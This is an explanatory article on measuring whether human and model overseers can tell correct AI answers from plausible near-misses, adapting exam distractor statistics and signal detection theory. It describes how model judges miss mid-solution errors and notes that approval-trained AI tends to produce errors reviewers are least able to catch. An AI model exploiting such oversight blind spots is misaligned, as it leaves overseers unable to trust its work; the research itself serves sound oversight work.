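# Measuring whether overseers can tell correct AI answers from plausible near-misses

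## Overseers, near-misses and two kinds of error

An *overseer* is a person or AI model that decides whether to accept an AI system's answers. Some overseers accept or reject a single answer, while others choose between several. Their hardest cases are *near-misses*, which are wrong answers close enough to a correct one that a competent overseer might accept them. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that the most common frustration in the programming site's yearly survey was with AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite".

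### Who oversees, and what their verdicts decide

Some overseers are crowd workers, who usually have no special training in the subject. Companies pay them by the task to rate or compare chatbot replies. Specialists such as physicians, lawyers and engineers assess answers that a layperson could not. Model judges, which are language models that assess answers, do a growing share of the work.

Many of these verdicts become training rewards. Reinforcement learning trains a model by strengthening whatever behaviour earns a high score, and an overseer can supply that score. An overseer who accepts a near-miss during training therefore rewards the model for producing it. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 report using a model judge to supply the score for tasks that are hard to verify.

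Verdicts also determine benchmark scores. *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on paid professional work, had experts from the relevant occupation rank unlabelled pieces of work side by side. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Even so, two experts agreed only 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

Overseers' verdicts also decide whether anyone uses the work. In software, a reviewer normally has to approve a proposed change (a "pull request") before it is added to the shared code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents said they were more willing to withhold approval from AI-written changes than from human-written ones when doubts remained, but the survey did not observe their reviews. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of the 14,304 developers who answered the question on trust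 said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it.

That condition is less safe than it sounds, because people can think a check is adequate when it misses the flaw. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes silently defective. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, or misread evidence of it.

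### One theorem, three proofs

Attempts to prove a simple theorem show what makes a near-miss different. The theorem is that if the square of a positive integer *n* is a multiple of 3, then *n* is also a multiple of 3. *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (Selden and Selden, 2003) collects university students' attempts to prove it, and three versions here are based on those.

*The correct version.* Any whole number that is not a multiple of 3 has the form 3*k* + 1 or 3*k* + 2. Squaring each gives

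(3*k* + 1)² = 3(3*k*² + 2*k*) + 1

(3*k* + 2)² = 3(3*k*² + 4*k* + 1) + 1

Both squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. So if a number is not a multiple of 3, neither is its square, and the theorem follows.

In the absurd version, the student supposes that *n*² is odd and a multiple of 3, then writes *n*² = (3*n* + 1)². This is impossible for a positive integer, because *n* would have to equal 3*n* + 1. The student then multiplies out the bracket, factorises the result incorrectly, and concludes that *n*² is a multiple of 3, which was assumed at the start. A second case, for even *n*², goes wrong in much the same way.

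*The near-miss.* Suppose *n*² = 3*x* for some whole number *x*. Then *n* · *n* = 3*x*. Thus 3 divides *n*.

Given the assumption, every line of the near-miss is true, but nothing before the word "thus" justifies the last line. Replacing 3 with 4 gives an argument that reads just as well, "*n* · *n* = 4*x*, thus 4 divides *n*", but it fails for *n* = 2, because 2² is a multiple of 4 and 2 is not. The step works for 3 because 3 is prime, and the proof never uses that fact.

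An overseer can refute the absurd proof by trying a number. With *n* = 1, the equation *n*² = (3*n* + 1)² becomes 1 = 16. Trying numbers on the near-miss reveals no error, because the theorem is true. The overseer will find the gap only by asking what justifies the final step. An overseer with a perfect record on absurd proofs may therefore never have done the kind of checking that near-misses require.

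Model judges show the same split. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, took 720 correct AI solutions to competition and school mathematics problems and used a program to introduce errors into copies of them. One edit changed only the final answer, so it no longer matched the working. Another changed a single number in the middle of the solution to a nearby value and kept the final answer. A third replaced the right answer with the same wrong value everywhere it occurred, so the working and conclusion agreed. The table shows the share of solutions each of three judges accepted.

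| Judge | Untouched | Wrong final answer only | One number changed mid-solution | Wrong answer throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 93% | 18% | 93% | 25% |
| Qwen3.6 | 98% | 34% | 98% | 54% |
| R1-distill (a small, older model) | 90% | 71% | 92% | 62% |

V4-Flash looks like a fairly strict marker when tested only on mismatched final answers, but it treated the mid-solution edits about as if it had not checked them. Some of these edits may be slips that a lenient human marker would forgive, because Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether each altered number fed into later steps. That would not explain the results in the last column, where the solutions contain more wrong mathematics than those with only a wrong final answer, yet the two larger judges accepted them more often. Those two judges mostly responded to whether the working agreed with the answer.

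Model judges' written explanations are consistent with this. *C2-Faith* (2026) compared the explanations OpenAI's o4-mini gave when it caught an altered step with those it gave when it missed one. When it wrongly accepted a step, it used phrases such as "directly follows". The altered steps it missed tended to contain more procedural words, such as "let" and "substitute", and fewer concrete formulas to check.

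How absurd an answer looks also depends on the reader. Selden and Selden showed their students' attempts to eight other undergraduates, all on a course that introduces proof. On first reading, three of the eight took the absurd version for a proof. One accepted the near-miss and three were unsure of it. The students did worst on a further argument, which in effect proves the converse (that if *n* is a multiple of 3, so is *n*²). Four accepted it and only two rejected it. Counting the correct proof as well, 46% of first verdicts were right. Eight students are too few to rank the arguments by difficulty, but the results show that a student still learning proof can miss a flaw that a mathematician sees immediately.

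### Verdict against truth

An answer is either correct or flawed, and the overseer either accepts or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes. From here on, the thing to detect is a flaw, so a *hit* is a flawed answer that the overseer rejects.

| | Overseer rejects | Overseer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is flawed** | Hit | Miss (false acceptance) |
| **Answer is correct** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

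Two rates summarise the table. The *hit rate*, *H*, is the share of flawed answers that the overseer rejects, and 1 − *H* is the false-acceptance rate. The *false-alarm rate*, *F*, is the share of correct answers that the overseer rejects. In the example above, rejecting the three-line proof is a hit and rejecting the proof by cases is a false alarm.

If every failure to accept counts as a rejection, V4-Flash had a hit rate of 82% on mismatched final answers, a hit rate of 7% on mid-solution edits and a false-alarm rate of 7%. It rejected solutions with mid-solution edits as often as sound ones, so its verdicts gave no information about whether a solution had been edited this way.

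Neither rate means much alone, since an overseer who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate. Overall accuracy does not repair this. If a share *p* of the answers is flawed, then

accuracy = *pH* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*)

and when *p* is large the false alarms almost vanish from the sum. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) raises the problem for scientific discovery, where valid solutions are rare. With five valid solutions among a hundred candidates, an overseer who rejects all of them is 95% accurate and has thrown away everything of value. The remedy proposed there is to put a low ceiling on false alarms and only then to catch as many flawed candidates as possible. In other settings the priorities may well differ. A false acceptance matters more when the answer is a drug order than when it is one of a hundred leads for an expert to look at.

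People who rely on approved work care about something else again, namely how much of it is bad:

flawed share of accepted answers = *p*(1 − *H*) / [*p*(1 − *H*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*)]

In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checked the output of an AI system that assesses teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and had a false-alarm rate of 10%. If one answer in five is flawed, and experts do as well on ordinary errors as on planted ones, they would accept about 83 of every hundred answers, and 11 of those would be flawed. Review would therefore lower the share of flawed answers from 20% to about 13%.

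Researchers name these rates differently because they disagree about which outcome is "positive". Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, define the true positive rate as the probability of accepting a correct answer, so the hit rate is their true *negative* rate. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) instead treats a fault planted in an AI agent's clinical work as the positive, and defines "sensitivity" as the share of faults that a judge catches. (Signal detection theory uses "sensitivity" differently, as explained later.) The terms correspond as follows.

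| Name used here | Where the flaw is the "positive" | Where the correct answer is the "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | True positive rate, recall | True negative rate |
| False-acceptance rate | False negative rate | False positive rate |
| False-alarm rate | False positive rate | False negative rate |

A reader who mixes up the columns can get a result backwards. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models write programs that check the work of AI agents, and reports true positive rates between 21% and 70%. A positive there is valid work, so the checkers failed to accept between 30% and 79% of good solutions. Their hit rates, meaning the share of bad work they caught, ran from 79% to 96%. A reader who mistook the true positive rates for hit rates would conclude that the checkers let a lot of bad work through.

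Other model judges err in the opposite direction. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the automatic verifiers that supply training rewards, finds that model-based verifiers lean towards accepting answers, with some exceptions. In one test, for example, AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones. Such a pattern might reflect a poor ability to spot flaws or just a readiness to reject, and distinguishing the two requires separate statistics.

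### The overseer as test-taker

People who write exams have long worked on a version of this problem. A multiple-choice question has one correct option, the *key*, and several wrong ones, the *distractors*. A distractor that nobody chooses doesn't help measure what test-takers know, and exam researchers have statistics for finding the ones that do. Those methods carry over if we treat the overseer as the test-taker and each AI answer as an *item*, or one unit of the test. A near-miss is then a good distractor, while the absurd proof is a poor one, at least for mathematicians, and almost everyone would get high marks on a test full of such items.

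The analogy is also a reason to specify what an overseer is good at, rather than just calling it "a good overseer". *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes two model judges assessing code. The larger, more expensive judge praised a bug in a task about time intervals. It solved the task itself only once in three attempts, and its own answers contained variants of the same misunderstanding. The smaller judge solved the task in all three attempts and was not fooled by the bug. Three attempts is a tiny sample, but the pattern is familiar from exam research, where a result depends on the combination of candidate and question.

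The analogy is loose in one respect. An exam candidate sees all the options together, knows that one of them is right, and can find it by elimination, whereas an overseer often sees only one answer. The experts in *GDPval* compared rival pieces of work, but a programmer reviewing a code change usually has no alternative to compare it with. Comparison probably helps, because an overseer who sees the three-line proof next to the proof by cases has a reason to ask how the shorter one could do without cases.

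It is harder to say how much seeing the arguments side by side helps. Selden and Selden had their undergraduates read the arguments one at a time and then go back over all of them together, and correct verdicts rose from 46% to 81%. Seeing the arguments together cannot account for the whole gain, because the figure had already reached 56% before the second reading began. The interviewer also asked questions throughout and, at the end, no longer accepted "unsure" as a reply.

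Overseers face another difficulty that exam candidates do not. Exam authors write distractors without knowing who will take the exam, whereas training on human approval shapes AI answers to the people who judge them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that the errors left after such training tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch.

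### Three questions

Judging how well overseers discriminate between correct answers and near-misses requires both rates, specifically for near-misses. A hit rate averaged over easy and hard flaws can hide a figure like V4-Flash's 7%.

An answer's presentation can affect overseers' verdicts, whether or not the answer is correct. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluent, well-structured answers encouraged human evaluators to trust them, fill in gaps and smooth over contradictions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found nearly the reverse with model overseers across 4,551 judgments on compliance tasks. An elaborate record of the work made some models reject correct answers, but did not make them miss errors. To isolate such effects, researchers have to vary the presentation while keeping the facts the same. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) does this by rewriting answers in a more authoritative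 tone, and by padding the flawed answer to about twice its length without removing the error.

The *expertise gap* is the distance between what a task demands and what the overseer could do unaided. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) uses "scalable oversight" to mean the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. It proposes studying this problem on tasks where specialists succeed and unaided laypeople fail, so that specialists can say afterwards who was right. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' errors are harder for a given model judge to detect, so the gap can widen even when the overseer stays as good as before. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with research tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They warn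 that some of the arguments AI systems produce for such tasks may be impossible for any human reviewer to follow.

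## What exam research has learned about attractive wrong answers

A good distractor must attract people who lack the knowledge that the question tests, but it must also be wrong beyond dispute, and these requirements are in tension. Exam researchers have rules for writing distractors and statistics for checking whether they worked. The simplest of these statistics need careful interpretation because they can mark a very good near-miss as faulty.

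### Writing a distractor

Exam writers usually start from mistakes that people actually make. Developers of concept inventories, which are multiple-choice tests of the basic ideas of a science, interview students with open-ended questions and turn the misconceptions they hear into distractors. They then interview students again with the finished questions. According to *Introduction to concept inventories for medical physics education*, some students are good at recognising correct answers they could not explain, and plausible distractors reduce that advantage.

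Testa, Toscano and Rosato (2018), in *Distractor Efficiency in an Item Pool for a Statistics Classroom Exam*, mention standard deviation as a topic that offers several mistakes that can be turned into wrong options. Suppose students are asked for the standard deviation of 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9, treated as a complete population. The mean is 5, and the squared distances from it add up to 32. Dividing by the eight observations gives a variance of 4, and its square root, 2, is the correct answer. A student who forgets the square root will answer 4, and one who stops at the sum of squares will answer 32. A student who divides by the number of distinct values (five) instead of the number of observations will get 2.53. Each of these wrong answers results from a particular misunderstanding. An option of −7 would not, and students could rule it out just by knowing that a standard deviation is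 never negative.

An option of 2.14 would cause a different problem. It is the answer if the numbers are a sample from a larger group, since the usual procedure then divides by seven. If the question did not say "complete population", a student who chose 2.14 could reasonably claim to be right. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, found this sort of fault in MedQA, a benchmark built from medical board exams. Some questions had options so similar that experts would have to debate best practice to choose between them. A near-miss shown to overseers should likewise contain a definite error. If specialists would disagree about whether an answer is flawed, an overseer who accepts it has not clearly made a mistake.

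The options should also look alike. Malec and Krzemińska-Adamek (2020), in *A Practical Comparison of Selected Methods of Evaluating Multiple-Choice Options*, repeat the usual advice to keep options about the same length and avoid grammatical cues. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* criticises a sample medical question that mixes complications, signs and treatments among its options. One option is much longer than the rest, and another contains the word "all", which an experienced exam-taker will assume makes it false. Candidates can use such cues without knowing any medicine. If the flawed AI answers in a test were always shorter or clumsier than the sound ones, an overseer could likewise achieve a high hit rate just by noticing style.

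### Counting how many people choose it

Experts cannot reliably predict which distractors will attract candidates. Rogausch, Hofer and Krebs (2010), in *Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations*, showed 37 experienced clinicians questions from a Swiss national medical exam and asked which wrong options candidates would most easily recognize as wrong. On questions where one or two of the four distractors had attracted fewer than 1% of candidates, an average of only 52% of the clinicians picked one of those. Random guessing would have been right between 25% and 50% of the time.

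Exam researchers therefore wait for the results and count. By convention, a distractor fails if fewer than 5% of test-takers choose it. The rule has an obvious weakness with easy questions, as Raymond, Stevens and Bucak (2018), in *The optimal number of options for multiple-choice questions on high-stakes tests*, point out. Suppose that 82% of candidates choose the key and that four distractors share the rest equally. Each distractor gets 4.5% and fails, although none of them could have done better without another doing worse. Raymond and colleagues propose a threshold that moves with the difficulty of the question:

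minimum share = 0.1 − 0.1 × proportion correct

When 50% of candidates answer correctly, this gives the traditional 5% threshold. The threshold drops to 1.8% when 82% answer correctly and rises to 8% when only 20% do.

The choice of rule greatly affects how many distractors fail. Raymond and colleagues examined 3,360 distractors in 840 questions from a licensing exam for physicians. Under the fixed rule, 58.9% of the distractors failed, compared with 34.7% under the moving threshold. The number of questions with no distractor that enough people chose was 97 under the fixed rule and 6 under the moving threshold. Much of the failure that looked like a result of poor writing occurred because the candidates knew the material.

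Even a distractor that very few candidates choose can help identify weaker candidates. In the Swiss exams, candidates who chose a distractor that attracted fewer than 1% of candidates typically scored 7.6 points below the median. For more popular distractors, the gap was 3.9 points. Rogausch and colleagues therefore prefer a cut-off of 1%, at least for exams that nearly everyone passes. Raymond and colleagues concede that any cut-off is arbitrary.

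The equivalent figure for an AI answer with a known flaw is the share of overseers who accept it. An error that nobody accepts is useless for measurement, but a small panel cannot establish that nobody would accept it. A flaw that would fool one overseer in ten has a 43% chance of fooling nobody on a panel of eight, the number of students in Selden and Selden's study of proofs.

### Comparing strong and weak test-takers

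Exam researchers judge a distractor by who chooses it as well as by how many do, because a badly worded question can mislead everyone. The simplest method is to rank test-takers by total score, then subtract the share of the bottom 27% who chose an option from the share of the top 27% who did. The result should be positive for the correct answer and negative for a distractor. A *functioning distractor* attracts enough test-takers overall and attracts weaker ones more than stronger ones.

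Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed (2009), in *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions*, applied both criteria to 514 four-option questions that teachers had written for seven nursing exams in Hong Kong. Of the 1,542 distractors, 52.2% functioned. The popularity criterion ruled out 35.1% and the discrimination criterion 30.6%, with 17.9% failing both and so counted in each figure. One in ten attracted nobody. Only 13.8% of the questions had three functioning distractors, and 12.3% had none. Teachers elsewhere seem to do about as well. *Examination of the Quality of Multiple-choice Items on Classroom Tests* reports that 45% of 3,819 distractors in university tests were flawed under similar criteria.

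These verdicts are less reliable for single distractors than for the whole set. Five of the seven nursing exams had fewer than 75 candidates. In a class of 73, a distractor passes the 5% rule only if at least four students choose it. The top and bottom groups contain about 20 students each.

On all seven exams, questions with three functioning distractors separated strong from weak students better than questions with none. On one exam, the correlation between answering a question correctly and the total score averaged 0.38 for questions with three functioning distractors and 0.09 for those with none. Tarrant and colleagues warn that this result follows partly from the definition of "functioning". A distractor counts as functioning only if weaker students prefer it, so a question with three of them is almost bound to separate strong from weak students.

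Studies that classify distractors by reading them avoid this circularity, but their results conflict. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* found that about 95% of students correctly answered questions with implausible distractors, and that those questions hardly separated prepared students from unprepared ones. In *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance*, implausible distractors raised average scores but did not affect the questions' discrimination. Better distractors probably make a test more discriminating, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

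Comparing high and low scorers can also expose a wrong answer key. In an example from Malec and Krzemińska-Adamek, 70% of low scorers but only 20% of high scorers chose the option marked correct. Another option, meant as a distractor, was chosen by 30% of low scorers and 80% of high scorers. Most likely, somebody marked the wrong option as correct.

### The point-biserial correlation and its correction

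Comparing two extreme groups ignores nearly half of the test-takers. The *point-biserial correlation* uses all of them. It is the ordinary correlation between total score and a variable that equals 1 for people who chose the option and 0 for everyone else:

*r* = [(*M*_D − *M*) / *S*] × √[*P*_D / (1 − *P*_D)]

Here *M*_D is the mean total score of those who chose the distractor, and *P*_D is the share of test-takers who chose it. *M* and *S* are the mean and standard deviation of everyone's scores. A distractor should have a negative *r*.

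Attali and Fraenkel (2000), in *The point-biserial as a discrimination index for distractors in multiple-choice items*, call this use of the statistic "theoretically wrong". The trouble lies in the comparison group. People who did not choose a given distractor include those who chose the key, but also those who chose some other distractor. If another distractor has drawn off the weakest candidates, the people who fell for this one may look good by comparison. Attali and Fraenkel's version keeps only the people who chose either the distractor or the key:

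*r*_DC = [(*M*_D − *M*_DC) / *S*_DC] × √(*P*_D / *P*_C)

*M*_DC and *S*_DC are the mean and standard deviation of scores in that smaller group, and *P*_C is the share of all test-takers who chose the key.

Testa and colleagues illustrate the difference with a distractor that attracts 12% of students. Its ordinary correlation is 0.05, so it fails, but its corrected correlation is −0.15. Among 635 distractors in their own statistics exam, 88.3% had a negative correlation by the ordinary formula and 95.3% by the corrected one.

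Some of that improvement may only reflect a more lenient measure, because the corrected correlation is almost always lower than the ordinary one. Malec and Krzemińska-Adamek compared the two for 1,820 distractors in an English test and found only five exceptions, with an average gap of 0.16. They required a corrected correlation below −0.15, partly to compensate for dropping another, stricter criterion, and they note that a corrected correlation above −0.15 roughly corresponds to a positive ordinary one. Testa and colleagues accepted any corrected correlation below zero.

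### Trace lines

A *trace line* can show that an option is most popular among test-takers with middling scores, which a correlation cannot do because it reduces the whole pattern to one number. To draw a trace line, researchers divide test-takers into groups by total score and plot the share of each group that chose the option. In the textbook case, the line for the key rises with total score and the lines for the distractors fall.

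Pan and Jiang (2022), in *Examining distractor qualities of pediatrics subject tests from a national assessment*, analysed the answers of 44,332 Chinese medical students to 19 five-option questions, which was enough data to draw such lines with little noise. Six of the 19 questions had well-functioning distractors, meaning that the corrected correlation averaged −0.30 or lower. Pan and Jiang also calculated an index of how closely the choice of wrong option was related to total score among students who answered the question wrongly. Five questions passed that test, and only three passed both. With so many students, chance is an unlikely explanation for the mismatch. The corrected correlation compares each distractor with the key, whereas the index compares the distractors with one another, so four distractors that attract equally weak students can do well on the correlation and badly on the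 index.

The trace line of a wrong answer can depart from the textbook pattern by rising before it falls. *Replicating analyses of item response curves* (2021) plots the answers of 6,584 American students to a question from the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation, a widely used physics test. The most popular wrong answer was most common among students with middling scores. A likely reason is that learners often replace a crude mistake with a better one before they reach the correct idea. In chemistry, *Using distractor-driven standards-based multiple-choice assessments and Rasch modeling* (2011) found series of misconceptions that fade one after another as students' overall performance improves.

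### A model in which the near-miss peaks in the middle

Bock (1972), in *Estimating item parameters and latent ability*, introduced a model that produces curves of this shape. In the *nominal response model*, each test-taker has an ability θ, usually scaled so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The probability of choosing option *k* is

*P*(*k*|θ) = exp(*a*ₖθ + *c*ₖ) / Σ exp(*a*ⱼθ + *c*ⱼ)

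where the sum runs over all the options. The intercept *c*ₖ sets how attractive the option is to an average test-taker, and the slope *a*ₖ sets how that changes with ability. Only differences between options matter. The log of the odds of choosing option *k* over option *j* is (*a*ₖ − *a*ⱼ)θ + (*c*ₖ − *c*ⱼ), so adding the same amount to every slope changes nothing. As Thissen and Cai, in *Nominal Categories Models*, explain, Bock's model is meant for responses with no predetermined order. That suits wrong answers, since researchers can estimate from the data which of them are closest to the truth.

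Consider an invented question with three options. The key has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, the near-miss has 0.3 and 0.7, and an absurd option has −1.3 and −1. The formula then gives these shares:

| Ability θ | Key | Near-miss | Absurd option |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 18% | 80% |
| −1 | 11% | 46% | 42% |
| 0 | 30% | 60% | 11% |
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 0.2% |

The weakest test-takers mostly choose the absurd option. By an ability of θ = −1.1, the near-miss is just as popular, and it is the most popular choice from there until θ = 1, where the key matches it. An option's share peaks where its slope equals the average slope of all the options, weighted by their popularity. For this near-miss, the peak is at about θ = −0.08, so test-takers of almost exactly average ability are the most likely to choose it.

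This near-miss fails the simple rules if ability follows a normal distribution and total scores reflect it perfectly. Under those assumptions, it attracts about 45% of the top 27% of test-takers and 40% of the bottom 27%. Because it attracts more high scorers than low scorers, it does not function by Tarrant and colleagues' definition. Its ordinary point-biserial correlation is 0.05, when it should be negative. Malec and Krzemińska-Adamek reject any question with a distractor that attracts a third or more of high scorers, so they would reject this one too.

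Yet the near-miss is the most informative wrong answer here. Among test-takers who can dismiss the absurd option, the more able are steadily more likely to choose the key over the near-miss. The simple rules go wrong because so many of the weakest test-takers choose the absurd option instead of the near-miss. Attali and Fraenkel's correction leaves them out, and the near-miss then passes comfortably, with a correlation of −0.28. The key attracts 10% of the bottom group and 53% of the top group, which would be very strange if someone had marked the wrong option as correct.

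Of the 910 questions in the English test, 19 failed only because a distractor was too popular with high scorers. Some of these may have been ambiguous and others excellent, and the only way to tell is to read them. Malec and Krzemińska-Adamek insist that statistics are secondary to a careful reading of the questions.

A rule can also make the opposite error and discard a near-miss because few people chose it, as data from the physics test show. Smith, Louis and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitatively ranking incorrect responses to multiple-choice questions using item response theory*, fitted a variant of Bock's model to 12,388 sets of answers. The variant first estimates ability from right and wrong answers alone, then estimates a slope for each wrong option. On one question about force, the wrong answer with by far the highest slope drew only 3% of responses, while another with a much lower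 slope drew 52%. An exam writer following the 5% rule would have deleted the wrong answer most closely associated with understanding physics. In this dataset, 3% is several hundred responses, but in a class of 73 it would be two students, too few to estimate a slope.

Ranking wrong answers by slope assumes, as Smith and colleagues state, that students who get most questions right also make better mistakes. This may not hold for every test. Haberman, Liu and Lee (2019), in *Distractor Analysis for Multiple-Choice Tests*, compare Bock's model with one in which the choice among wrong options is unrelated to ability. The same comparison would be a sensible check before ranking AI errors this way. The gain in precision is also limited, partly because very able people make few mistakes to model. Drasgow, Levine and colleagues (1989), in *Modeling incorrect responses to multiple-choice items with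 multilinear formula score theory*, found that modelling the wrong answers to an arithmetic test gave moderately more information about people of low to slightly above average ability.

### From exam candidates to overseers

Bock's model applies directly to overseers who choose between several AI answers. When an overseer instead accepts or rejects one answer at a time, the data form a grid with a row for each overseer, a column for each answer and a verdict in each cell. An overseer's total score is the number of correct verdicts across both sound and flawed answers. Researchers examining a particular answer should leave it out of that total. Otherwise, if its reference label is wrong, overseers who agree with the label gain an undeserved point.

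For each flawed answer, researchers can then compare how often weak, middling and strong overseers accept it. The figures below are invented.

| Flawed answer | Weak overseers accept | Middling overseers accept | Strong overseers accept | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0% | 0% | The flaw is too obvious to measure anything |
| B | 70% | 45% | 15% | The answer separates good overseers from bad ones |
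| C | 35% | 60% | 30% | Weak overseers reject what they cannot follow |
| D | 30% | 50% | 80% | The reference label may be wrong |

When overseers judge a single flawed answer, everyone who does not accept it has rejected it, which is the correct verdict. The comparison group therefore includes no one who chose another distractor, as it can in a multiple-choice exam, and the ordinary point-biserial correlation needs no correction.

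The middle peak also needs a different explanation when overseers see only one answer. In the invented exam question, the weakest people chose the absurd option over the near-miss, but these overseers have no such option. If acceptance still peaks in the middle, as with answer C, the weakest overseers may be rejecting anything unfamiliar. Checking whether they also reject many correct answers would test this.

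It also matters whether overseers' mistakes fall on the same answers. Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026), in *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, measure this for exams with *entropy*, which is highest when choices are spread evenly and lowest when they are all the same. Suppose 16 of 20 students answer a question wrongly. If all 16 choose the same distractor, the entropy among the wrong answers is 0 bits, and the students probably share a misconception. If the 16 split evenly among four distractors, the entropy is 2 bits, which is what guessing would produce. On a standard mechanics test, Diener and colleagues found that when wrong answers were most concentrated, most of them matched a misconception that researchers had documented in interviews. A majority vote could correct false acceptances that are scattered across a panel of overseers, but if the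 whole panel accepts the same flawed answer, adding more overseers of the same kind will not help.

Answer D is the hardest to interpret, because the overseers with the best records are the ones who mostly accept it. In an exam, the key's trace line can confirm or dispel the suspicion that an answer is mislabeled. A single AI answer has no key to compare it with, so someone has to check the answer itself.

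Truong and colleagues have tried this kind of screening on AI benchmarks, with models as the test-takers. If a benchmark measures one ability, models that answer one question correctly should tend to do well on the others. They searched nine benchmarks for questions that broke this pattern, and reviewers then read the 50 most suspicious questions in each. In the best case, 84% of the 50 had a real fault. One faulty question was an arithmetic problem about ice cream whose answer is seven dollars. The automatic grader had accepted "$7" but marked "$7.00" wrong. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) also counts questions that depend on formatting quirks among the bad items in AI benchmarks.

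This kind of screening needs many varied test-takers. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, whereas Taşaltı and colleagues' comparison of model judges had three. Models with similar training can also share a misconception. If a shared misconception leads all the best-scoring overseers to accept a flawed answer, the statistics will make a correct label look suspect.

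## Telling the ability to see a flaw apart from the readiness to reject

An overseer may reject correct answers because they cannot tell them from flawed ones, or because they are too ready to reject. The first kind of overseer needs more skill or better tools, whereas the second may only need a different instruction about when to reject. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) recount in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that radiologists in the 1940s found that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently. This was partly because some radiologists needed less evidence than others to call an image abnormal. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists first applied to perception, measures the ability to see a flaw separately from the readiness to reject.

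### Two distributions and a threshold

The theory supposes that every answer has an apparent wrongness, meaning how wrong it looks to the overseer. Some correct answers look suspicious because they use an unfamiliar method, and some flawed ones look fine, but flawed answers look worse on average. In the simplest version, apparent wrongness is normally distributed for both correct and flawed answers, with the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit of measurement. Correct answers average 0 and flawed answers average *d*′, the overseer's *sensitivity*. Near-misses have an apparent wrongness close to that of ordinary correct answers.

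The overseer rejects any answer whose apparent wrongness exceeds a threshold *t*. With a lower threshold, the overseer catches more flaws but also rejects more correct answers. Only a larger *d*′, meaning less overlap between the distributions, can raise the hit rate and lower the false-alarm rate at the same time.

Both rates are areas under a normal curve. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*, then *F* = Φ(−*t*) and *H* = Φ(*d*′ − *t*). The function *z* reverses Φ, so *z*(0.84) is about 1, because 84% of a normal distribution lies below the point one standard deviation above its mean. It follows that *z*(*F*) = −*t* and *z*(*H*) = *d*′ − *t*, and subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

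*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

The *criterion*, *c*, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two averages, *t* − *d*′/2. In terms of the two rates,

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

At *c* = 0, the overseer misses flawed answers as often as it rejects correct ones. A negative *c* means the overseer is quick to reject, and a positive *c* means it is lenient.

Two invented overseers show why the distinction matters.

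| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 84% | 98% |
| False-alarm rate | 16% | 52% |
| *d*′ | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| *c* | 0.00 | −1.05 |
| Accuracy if half the answers are flawed | 84% | 73% |
| Flawed share of accepted answers if 5% are flawed | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Share of all answers rejected if 5% are flawed | 19% | 54% |

A and B see flaws equally well, and B would produce A's results if it raised its threshold for rejecting by about one standard deviation. Someone who ranked the two by accuracy would still choose A, and someone who cared only about flawed work slipping through would choose B. A smaller share of the answers B accepts are flawed, but B rejects 54 of every hundred answers, and 49 of those 54 are correct.

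Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate is a common shortcut. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses it to test whether model reviewers notice that an answer relies on a legal clause no longer in force. Each faulty answer has a matched correct answer as a control, so a reviewer who flags everything scores zero. A catch counts only if the reviewer also names the right clause and the right reason. But Stanislaw and Todorov point out that the subtraction does not fully separate skill from readiness to reject. It gives A 0.68 and B 0.46, although their sensitivity is the same.

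The formulas also settle some questions about overseers described earlier.

| Overseer and type of flaw | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM, wrong answers | 98% | 39% | 2.33 | −0.89 |
| Education experts in *EduPanel*, planted errors | 44% | 10% | 1.13 | 0.72 |
| V4-Flash, wrong final answer only | 82% | 7% | 2.39 | 0.28 |
| V4-Flash, one number changed mid-solution | 7% | 7% | 0.00 | 1.48 |

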